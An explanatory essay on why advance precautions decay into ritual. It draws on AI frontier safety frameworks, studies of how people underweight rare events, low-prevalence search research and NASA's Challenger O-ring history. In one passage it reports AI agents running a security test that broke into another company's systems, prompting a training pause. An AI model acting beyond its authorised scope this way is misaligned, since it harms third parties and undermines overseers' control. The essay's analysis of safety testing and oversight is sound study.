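# Why precautions adopted ahead of need tend to decay into ritual

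## What is a precaution adopted ahead of need?

In December 2023, OpenAI published rules for a kind of AI model it did not yet have, one that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The first model it judged to have reached that level, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had by then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

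Rules like these are precautions adopted ahead of need. People adopt them while the present danger is small or absent, because they expect danger later. The rules first appeared in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which comes close to this definition in a footnote explaining "proactive" as developing the science "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary". Most familiar precautions address a present danger. Seat belts, for example, guard against crashes that already kill people every day, so anyone who doubts them can look at the casualties. In 2023, no model could cause the casualties these rules were meant to prevent, so there were none to look at.

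The Astra case is not an entirely clean example. OpenAI originally set its top level for hacking ability, "Critical", at a model that could break into "all software projects". The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed this to many well-defended critical systems, which a model can manage sooner, and OpenAI judged Astra by the newer wording. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's own security tests also broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response. It is hard to judge from outside how much of the caution over Astra came from the existing framework and how much from this recent accident.

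### Standing precautions and conditional commitments

A standing precaution is something people do now, every day, to guard against a later danger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted several in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It promised that only staff whose jobs required it would have access to its model weights, the stored numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model (Anthropic, 2023). It also promised to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months and to have a named officer report to the board each quarter. It made these promises even though it stated that merely possessing its current models posed no significant risk of catastrophe.

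A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to act later if a stated condition is met. In the general form given in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. The paper's example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't store the model that securely, it should not keep it.

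In practice, keeping the promise depends on daily work. Somebody has to test for the condition, or nobody will know when it has come true. Some protections also take so long to build that a company can't wait for the condition before starting. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that the security for its fourth level would take new research and several years of planning.

Standing precautions decay into empty routine when staff still run the test and file the report but the result no longer matters to anyone. A conditional commitment has less routine to decay, because most of it goes unused until its condition is met. It is most vulnerable when it falls due, or in the months just before, because the company that has to bear the burden also wrote the document and can rewrite it (as Anthropic (2026) did that February, before its models reached the policy's higher levels).

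### Frontier safety frameworks

AI developers combine both kinds of measure in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. A capability threshold is the stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

Anthropic based its policy on an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing, and modeled its structure on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is strictly a set of safeguards, though people also speak of "an ASL-3 model". ASL-1 was for systems that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars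 in damage. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate unaided. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic pointed out that the comparison with biosafety fails at the higher levels. The highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, so a laboratory knows what it has to contain, but the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training a model that needed ASL-3.

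A scheme of this kind depends heavily on measurement, as its testing schedule shows. A developer that tests only occasionally may train past the danger point between two tests. Anthropic therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It also aimed to set the alarm at about a sixth of D, the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that does not trigger the alarm at one test has used less than D/6, so even if it triggers the alarm at the next, it has used less than 4D/6, or two thirds of D, and is still below the danger point. This reasoning is sound provided somebody can locate D/6. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not predict the size of this buffer with confidence.

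OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It set four levels of risk (low, medium, high, critical) in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score each model with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower in every area, and could develop one further only if that score was high or lower. An internal team would report every month. Leadership would make the decisions, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

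Google DeepMind published a similar framework in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the first version did not tie particular safeguards to particular levels and let the company choose case by case. Then, in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to state the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

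### Why the companies acted early

The simplest reason to adopt a precaution before it is needed is lead time. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many of the protections a dangerous model would need, such as hardened security, take a long time to put in place, and that it would forecast its models' abilities so it could start on them early enough. Anthropic thought the next generation of models might already qualify for ASL-3 and expected the requirements to apply within a year or two. That forecast was good, as Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after publishing the policy.

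A public promise also let a company put pressure on itself. In its account of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic describes the original policy as an internal "forcing function", a rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If staff cannot launch a model without a certain safeguard, building the safeguard becomes part of the launch. Anthropic says this pressure led it to develop filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also hoped rivals would copy the policy and governments would later write something like it into law. Both happened to some degree. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks within months, by Anthropic's account. California, New York and the European Union have since moved towards requiring developers to publish frameworks of their own. Anthropic is an interested party, and it gave this account two and a half years after the original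 policy, in a post explaining why the policy had to change. But at least the claim that the policy made the company work faster has earlier support. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying, before any model needed ASL-3, that its security and safety teams had to recruit quickly to be ready in time.

People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can sign the same if-then commitment, because the first group thinks it will bring real protections before long and the second thinks it will require little more than some testing. The Carnegie Endowment counts this as a benefit, and it surely helped get frameworks adopted. But some of those who agree do so because they never expect to have to act on the commitment, so broad agreement is poor evidence of what the signatories will do if dangerous models do appear.

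### When a measure has become a ritual

A measure is a ritual when people still perform or display it after it has stopped reducing risk or changing decisions. Outsiders can rarely see this directly, but they can look for signs of it.

One sign that a precaution has become a ritual is that it never changes a decision, though this sign can mislead when the danger is absent. Suppose a company tests its models every few months for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and for three years the tests find no such ability and the company carries on as before. A perfectly good test would produce the same record if the models lacked the ability. Whether the test is a ritual depends on what the company would have done if a model had shown the ability. If managers would have kept the launch date anyway, the test was a ritual for all three years.

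It is also a bad sign if nobody checks whether the measure works. Companies can hire experts to try to defeat a safeguard, or stage an emergency and see what people do. Anthropic promised in 2023 to test its own procedure for pausing training, and OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year. When a year goes by with no drill and nobody asks why, the drills are on their way to existing only on paper. A related question is whether anyone would notice a failure, and how soon, if the software that monitors a model crashed on a Friday night. Household smoke alarms chirp when the battery runs low because a dead alarm is otherwise silent, just as a working one is when there is no smoke.

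Several terms describe related problems. Compliance theatre is activity that shows conformity to an audience, such as a regulator or the press, without reducing the risk. Safety clutter consists of procedures, documents and roles that an organisation keeps in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. Sociologists use decoupling for a gap between formal rules and practice, or between practice and its intended result. Diane Vaughan's term normalization of deviance describes how an organisation comes to accept as normal what it first treated as a danger sign.

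Breaking a rule openly is a different case. In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The late tests broke the letter of the policy but probably did no harm. The weak tests are more worrying, because a test that runs on schedule but understates what the model can do is close to being a ritual, even if Anthropic thought a large error was unlikely. Somebody checked the tests, recorded the gap and began to track it, which kept them from becoming a ritual.

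Deliberate repeal is also different from decay into ritual. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. People with the authority to change the rule did so publicly and gave a reason that others can dispute. Such a repeal may be wise, or it may be a retreat. When a rule becomes a ritual, it stays in force and everyone appears to follow it, so there is no decision to dispute.

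### When nothing happens

Results mostly don't show which precautions work. While the danger is absent, nothing happens whether a precaution is working, broken or unnecessary.

A quiet period provides little evidence about whether a safeguard works. Suppose a working safeguard would prevent every disaster, while a broken one would let through one every hundred years on average. Ten quiet years are certain if the safeguard works and about 90 per cent likely if it is broken (0.99^10). Someone who began with even odds on whether it works should end the decade roughly 52 or 53 per cent confident that it does. If the danger has not yet arrived, quiet years are equally likely either way and the odds should not move.

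AI companies adopted safeguards before their models needed them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, until then, it had trusted its models to be safe in the areas it tracked because they were not capable enough to do severe harm, even without safeguards. The absence of AI catastrophes up to that point was therefore not evidence for or against the safeguards.

Evidence that a precaution works usually has to come from a danger that testers simulate. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, refused 59 per cent. Filters and monitoring provide further protection, so the lower figure does not mean that four attacks in ten would have succeeded. But the difference is large, and nobody could have discovered it by counting the days without a disaster. Such tests take money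 and skilled people, and someone has to decide to run them. An employee who carries out a routine check gets no such feedback. They see the time and effort it takes, but the result looks the same as if they had skipped it.

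## Why do people drop their guard while nothing goes wrong?

Psychologists can recreate that employee's position with two buttons. Greg Barron and Ido Erev asked people to choose between two unmarked buttons on a screen 400 times, and showed them the result after each press. One button always lost them 3 points. The other lost them 32 points one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. The second button was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points a press, but people chose it 60 per cent of the time, as Barron and Yechiam report in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (2009).

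Skipping a tedious safety check is much like pressing the second button. It usually saves a little effort, but in rare cases it leads to a large loss.

When Barron and Erev turned the losses into prizes, so that people chose between a sure 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of 32, only 28 per cent of choices went to the gamble, so a taste for gambling does not explain the earlier result. Nor does a tendency to gamble to escape losses and play safe with gains, because another pair of games showed the opposite pattern. People took a 90 per cent chance of winning 10 over a sure 9 in 56 per cent of choices, but took a 90 per cent chance of losing 10 over a sure loss of 9 in only 37 per cent. In all four games, most choices went to the button that usually gave the better result. Psychologists call this underweighting rare events, which means that people act as if a rare outcome were even rarer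 than it is.

### A handful of past results

The leading explanation is that people judge an option by a small sample of what has happened before. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who learned the odds by trying buttons with people who read the same odds on a screen. The first group could press each button as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one for real money. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, 72 per cent of those who had tried the buttons took the gamble, against 36 per cent of those who had read the odds. Only 25 people in each group faced this problem, so the percentages are rough, but the groups differed in the predicted direction in all six problems.

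People in the first group typically stopped after 15 presses, or about seven per button. An event with a 10 per cent chance per press has a 48 per cent chance of never appearing in seven presses (0.9^7). Even people who press longer tend to see too few such events. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each press such a button 20 times and should see the event twice on average. About 392 of them would see it once or never, and 323 would see it three times or more. The problem gets much worse for rarer events. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, notes that a sample of k results will probably miss an event of probability p whenever (1 − p)^k is above one half. That means samples of up to 13 results for a one-in-twenty event, and up to 692 for a one-in-a-thousand event.

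This can't fully explain the 400-press game, since anybody who pressed that long had seen plenty of losses. The explanation there has to be that people act on only a few of the results they have seen, though it is less clear which few. Erev describes experiments that count against their relying on the latest ones. After a rare and extreme result, people were least likely to make the choice it favoured three rounds later, and most likely to make it 11 to 16 rounds later. He suggests that people look for past situations resembling the present one and repeat what worked best in them. Few past situations resemble the aftermath of a disaster, so people have even less to go on after one.

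People quickly give a written warning less weight once they start seeing results. In another experiment that Erev reports, people read a full description of two options with the same average loss: a sure loss of 1 or a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. They chose each option about equally often before seeing any results, but after five rounds of results they chose the gamble 65 per cent of the time.

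Precautions adopted ahead of need are exposed to this change. A company adopts one based on a written description of what could go wrong, and people who read the description may, if anything, give the rare disaster too much weight. The staff who then carry out the precaution learn from experience, almost all of which is uneventful. Someone can vote for a rule in good faith and be skipping it two months later.

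Barron and Yechiam found that people who skip a precaution may still believe in the danger. In their experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15 per cent chance of losing 20. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance that the risky option would lose them points on the next round. Their estimates averaged 27 per cent, when the observed rate was about 16 per cent, yet they chose the risky option in 80 per cent of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the danger but chose as if they underestimated it.

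This was a small study with tiny stakes, and students who thought a loss was more likely did tend to avoid the risky button. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to maintain a precaution with posters and reminder emails, because these students already overestimated the danger.

### Seat belts, flood insurance and car radios

In the 1970s, most American motorists knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them despite repeated advertising campaigns. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein thought that drivers were reacting to the odds on a single trip. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On nearly every trip, buckling up takes some effort and brings no visible benefit, so drivers who don't bother save the effort and still get home safely.

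Over a lifetime, an American who made 800 car trips a year for fifty years would make 40,000 trips, with about a 1 per cent chance of a fatal accident and a 33 per cent chance of at least one disabling injury. Slovic and colleagues gave 79 people, mostly students, either these lifetime figures or the figures for a single trip. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to wear a seat belt more often as a result, while 10 per cent of those who saw the single-trip figures thought their use would change. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 78 per cent in the lifetime group and 54 per cent in the single-trip group.

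I would not put much weight on the size of that difference.

Each group also read a statement telling them what to conclude (that belts were "just not necessary", or that they were "quite important"), and nobody checked whether people wore belts afterwards. Slovic and colleagues doubted that the new attitude would last through a long run of safe trips.

People show the same reluctance to pay for protection against unlikely events when they buy insurance. In a farm management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, players could insure against five natural hazards for $500 each. Rarer hazards caused bigger losses, so the average loss was the same for all five. Cover was bought by 73 per cent of players when the hazard had a 25 per cent chance of striking, but by 33 per cent when it had a 0.2 per cent chance and would have cost them the farm. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite,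 because a ruinous loss is the one people can least afford to bear themselves. Some people seem to treat insurance as an investment and want a reasonable chance of getting something back.

Real households behaved much like the players. Flood insurance sold badly in the United States even when subsidies covered 90 per cent of the premium. George Bernstein, then the Federal Insurance Administrator, told a Senate subcommittee that most owners had bought fire insurance only when banks required it for a mortgage.

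Car radios in Israel are a better example of a decaying precaution, because the owners had chosen the precaution and paid for it. In the late 1990s, most Israeli buyers of new cars paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which reduced the risk of theft if the driver removed it when parking. Within two weeks, most of them had stopped removing it, according to earlier research that Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) recount in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*.

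### What a clean record can establish

An owner who stopped detaching the panel might say he had learned something from two weeks without a theft. How much had he learned?

Suppose each night carries the same independent chance p of a theft. The chance that n nights all pass safely is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

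(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 safe trials, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

For 14 nights, the approximation gives 21 per cent and the exact formula 19 per cent. After a quiet fortnight, the owner could not rule out a thief who came once a week on average. A driver who makes 800 trips in a year without a disabling injury has an upper bound of 3/800 on his risk per trip, 375 times the one in 100,000 that Slovic and colleagues estimated. He would need 300,000 safe trips, or 375 years of driving, to bring the bound down to their estimate. NASA completed 24 shuttle flights before it lost Challenger, and that record could not rule out a failure rate of one in nine.

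Even this weak conclusion holds only if future trials resemble past ones. With a precaution adopted ahead of need, people expect them not to.

Suppose an AI model has handled 30,000 tasks without a serious incident. The upper bound on the incident rate is then 3/30,000, or one in 10,000 tasks. But an incident occurs only if a task gives the model the chance to do serious harm (probability q) and the safeguard fails on that task (probability f). The clean record limits only the product of q and f. If the model is weak and only one task in a million gives it that chance, the company should expect 0.03 incidents in 30,000 tasks even if the safeguard always fails.

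Now the company releases a stronger model, and one in a hundred of its tasks is dangerous. Over the next 30,000 tasks, there will be about 300 incidents if the safeguard always fails and about three if it fails one time in a hundred. The old record fits both cases almost equally well.

Staged attacks, such as OpenAI's attempts to trick Astra, measure f directly. If the company stages 300 independent attacks and the safeguard blocks them all, the same rule puts f below about 1 per cent. These results are far better evidence about f than the 30,000 quiet tasks, as long as the staged attacks resemble what real attackers will do.

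### Searching for something that is almost never there

Some precautions depend on people who look for a danger all day, such as airport screeners or doctors reading mammograms. They may do every check on their list and still miss the danger because they so rarely see one.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got much the same result in 2007 by asking people to find tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The miss rate was 10 per cent when half the pictures contained a tool,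 19 per cent when a tenth did, and 31 per cent when a fiftieth did.

Fleck and Mitroff also found that many of these people had seen the tool, but had got into a rhythm of pressing the "absent" key and pressed it before they could stop themselves. When another group could press a key to reverse their previous answer, they missed only 10 per cent of the rarest tools, and rarity no longer made a statistically detectable difference. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that a chance to correct mistakes did not remove the effect of rarity in harder searches. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key-pressing explained misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

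Later work leaves little doubt that the effect exists. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searching for rare targets were about as good as before at telling a target from clutter, but they wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was large but probably overestimated. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, instead attributes most misses to drifting attention.

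Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this by having specialists read the same set of mammograms in two settings. HealthManagement.org's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers when these appeared in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancers were common. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. He did not think doctors could fix this by reminding themselves how important the job was.

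People seem to miss the rarest targets most often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in the game Airport Scanner. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For real baggage screeners, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent. Rarity has a much smaller effect in the laboratory, so other things must have been going wrong as well.

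In most of life, it makes sense to demand more evidence for something rare. An odd shape in a suitcase is almost certainly not a bomb. A screener who stops every odd shape will delay thousands of harmless passengers, and people stop trusting a warning system that is nearly always wrong. But demanding more evidence becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, which is usually true where people have set up a precaution.

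### Putting the missing events back

If people miss things because they rarely see them, one remedy is to show them those things more often. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training.

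There is reasonable evidence that inserting test targets helps. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing misses, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts take searchers away from their real work, so Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered test targets throughout the task instead. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, with hardly any false alarms. The paper also cites research in which airports that used Threat Image Projection detected more threats than airports that didn't. Governments classify the system's performance data, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

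Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every search made their shift towards "nothing there" larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Inserted targets work mainly by making the target seem more common. In Becker's last experiment, they helped with frequently tested targets even when searchers got no feedback.

Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend a similar scheme for breast screening, where two readers normally examine each image. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures, so they wanted targets to stay common throughout. They assigned one reader to each image and used the time saved to show extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In a laboratory test with simulated tumours, readers found more of the real targets but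 also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing improvement over double reading in how well readers told images with targets from those without, and decided not to recommend a clinical trial. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial readers, none of them working radiologists. Some people would accept more false alarms in order to find more tumours where a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

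Another of Becker's experiments reveals a more serious problem for precautions adopted ahead of need. People searched for two rare targets, the letters T and O, and for some of them every inserted test showed the same letter. That group got better at finding that letter but not the other. An AI company that tests its reviewers with last year's attacks may therefore keep them alert only to those attacks. Becker and colleagues used very simple shapes, and they think a varied set of weapons might make screeners more alert to weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this.

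### Making carelessness cost something every time

Another way to supply the missing feedback is to attach a small, immediate penalty to carelessness. Modern cars chime when somebody fails to buckle up. The chime is a much milder punishment than a crash, but it sounds on every trip when somebody is unbelted.

Once people learn from experience, a small fine that comes every time is likely to deter them better than a severe fine that comes rarely, because they come to give the rare fine too little weight, as they do other rare events. A manager who relies on how people respond to written descriptions might wrongly conclude that rare, severe fines deter best. Erev notes that most people who read a description of the two options would rather lose 5 for certain than take a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

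Small is important here. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, gave 85 people three buttons:

| Button | Usual result | Chance of losing 20 points | Average per press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 points or nothing | None | 1.35 |
| Low-risk | 2 points | 3% | 1.34 |
| High-risk | 1.5 points | 6% | 0.21 |

They then taxed the low-risk button but not the high-risk one. With no tax, people had accidents (losses of 20 points) in an estimated 1.9 per cent of rounds. A tax of 0.4 points reduced this to 1.4 per cent, as people moved to the safe button, but a tax of 0.8 points raised it again to 1.8 per cent. The higher tax cut the low-risk button's usual payoff to 1.2 points, below the high-risk button's usual 1.5. People chose the high-risk button 23 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent under the lower tax, although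 it was by far the worst of the three on average.

In that first experiment, the heavy tax did no worse than no tax, but without the moderate tax's benefit. A second experiment, with 161 people and a safe button that paid a fixed amount, compared the two taxes again. When the safe button paid little, the accident rate after the first 25 rounds was 3.6 per cent under the heavy tax and 2.5 per cent under the moderate one. When it paid more, the rates were 2.3 and 1.9 per cent. Yakobi and colleagues had predicted that the heavy tax would help when the safe button paid more, but it did not.

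The harm came from penalizing one kind of recklessness but not a worse kind, so it isn't an argument against penalties in general. But people who write rules often see only the behaviour that goes through official channels. If a company's approved system for running experimental models is slow and irritating enough, some engineers will run them somewhere with no monitoring.

The alternative is to reward the careful choice slightly, most of the time. Plonsky and colleagues tested this with a game about infection. Groups of four played 60 rounds, knowing all the payoffs. A reckless choice earned 1 point but carried a 2 per cent chance of losing 60. A responsible choice earned nothing and was safe unless someone else in the group was reckless, in which case the responsible players faced the same 2 per cent chance of losing 60. Players chose recklessly 91 per cent of the time. Some of this was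 reasonable, because a player gains nothing from being careful once somebody else is reckless.

Then the researchers offered other groups a third option, meant to represent a health app. It usually earned 2 points but lost 19 points a tenth of the time, and it gave no protection against reckless players. On average it was always worse than the responsible choice. Players chose it 62 per cent of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16 per cent. Nobody trying to get the best average would have picked the app, so this is better evidence that people follow the usual result than the 91 per cent figure is.

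Plonsky and colleagues also tried the idea in a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic. When a contact-tracing app began saving employees a little time each day, the share who used it more than tripled. Usage stayed high for at least four weeks, twice as long as most of the Israeli drivers kept detaching their radio panels, but a precaution adopted ahead of need may have to last for years.

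## How do standards slip without a decision to lower them?

Standards can slip even in an organisation that writes them down, has engineers report every departure from them, and requires senior approval before going ahead. NASA did all of this with the space shuttle, but on 28 January 1986 it launched Challenger with a type of seal that its own engineers had objected to since 1977. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

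In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a sequence that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, went through repeatedly. Engineers found a sign of danger and officially acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, they judged the next sign of danger against the damage they had just accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

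### From no damage to some damage

Thiokol built each booster from steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them.

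The first sign of danger came in a 1977 test, before any shuttle had flown. Thiokol pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The designers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol did not expect the gap to cause serious trouble and planned no further tests of it.

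Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. That October he wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, warning that leaking gas could cause a catastrophic failure. They sent another a year later, and the Commission found no reply to either.

In November 1980, NASA listed the shuttle's booster joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup seal, a second rubber ring. According to the same entry, this ring lost compression once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure, and nobody knew whether it would seal again. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the backup, and that December they changed the rating to "Criticality 1", which meant that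 the joint had none. The shuttle had flown five times by then, and it kept flying with the same joint.

The rings were about 0.28 inches thick. Four of the flights that damaged them show how the accepted level moved:

| Launch | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
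| February 1984 | Erosion of up to 0.040 inches, in two joints | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, found that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, and cleared the next flight |
| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the first ring in two joints, after unusually cold weather | Thiokol warned that the next flight might do the same, and called this acceptable |
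| April 1985 | Gas had eaten 0.171 inches into a first ring and 0.032 inches into its backup | NASA made the problem a formal bar to launch, then waived the bar for every later flight |

The 1984 laboratory test was real evidence of how much damage a ring could survive, and engineers who learn that a part can take more wear than they thought should report it. But the test did not explain why gas was reaching a ring that it was never supposed to touch. Once 0.090 inches had become the limit, a ring that had lost 0.040 inches seemed to have plenty of margin. Then the April 1985 flight produced erosion of nearly twice the calculated maximum in a joint near the nozzle, and the shuttle flew again that summer.

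Damage to the shuttle's boosters had become ordinary by the time of Challenger's last flight. Engineers had found erosion on 14 of the previous 24 flights, including nine of the last ten, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). The review quotes a manager responsible for the boosters, who explained afterwards that because NASA accepted and expected erosion, it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. He thought the January launch carried essentially the same risk as every flight since erosion first appeared, which was a reasonable view if the previous flights were the standard.

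On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature for which they had flight experience. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F. NASA's managers wanted proof that the cold was dangerous, although the original standard required proof that the booster joint was safe. The engineers could not prove the danger, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

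### The rules that nobody broke

NASA's rules allowed the actions that Vaughan at first took for violations. A waiver, for instance, was a NASA procedure with its own paperwork, although the word can suggest dodging a requirement. Vaughan had believed the popular account, that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, because she was looking for a case of corporate-style misconduct to study. About halfway through a year of reading testimony, she realised that she "had made a tremendous mistake", as she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*.

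According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the official investigators were harsher. They concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell senior shuttle officials or act promptly. Some of the record supports them. Marshall never entered the November 1981 erosion in its problem-tracking system, although it entered other flight anomalies. So Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is probably a little too generous. But it fits the main decisions, which were properly reviewed and signed. An auditor checking in 1985 whether NASA was following its procedures would have found little wrong.

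Vaughan also explains why so few people outside the group working on the joint saw what was happening. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary arrangements keep people from knowing things, even when nobody is hiding them. Specialists understand their own part, reports get shorter as they move up, and people at each level mostly see the conclusions of those below them.

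NASA's handling of the second O-ring is a good example. In 1980, a committee checking whether the shuttle was fit to fly reported, based on a telephone conference, that the second ring was mainly there for testing the first and that the joint did not need a backup. George Hardy, who had managed the booster project, later testified that a backup was a design requirement and that he had no idea why the committee thought otherwise. Ray's memos apparently never reached Thiokol.

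The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, or that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. An official who reads only that a risk is "acceptable" cannot tell that the standard for "acceptable" was stricter five years earlier.

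### Cost, workload and a boundary nobody can see

Vaughan's account explains how a group can persuade itself to accept more risk. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was more interested in why groups tend to move in that direction. His 1997 model, which *Rasmussen and practical drift* sets out, represents an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third results in an accident.

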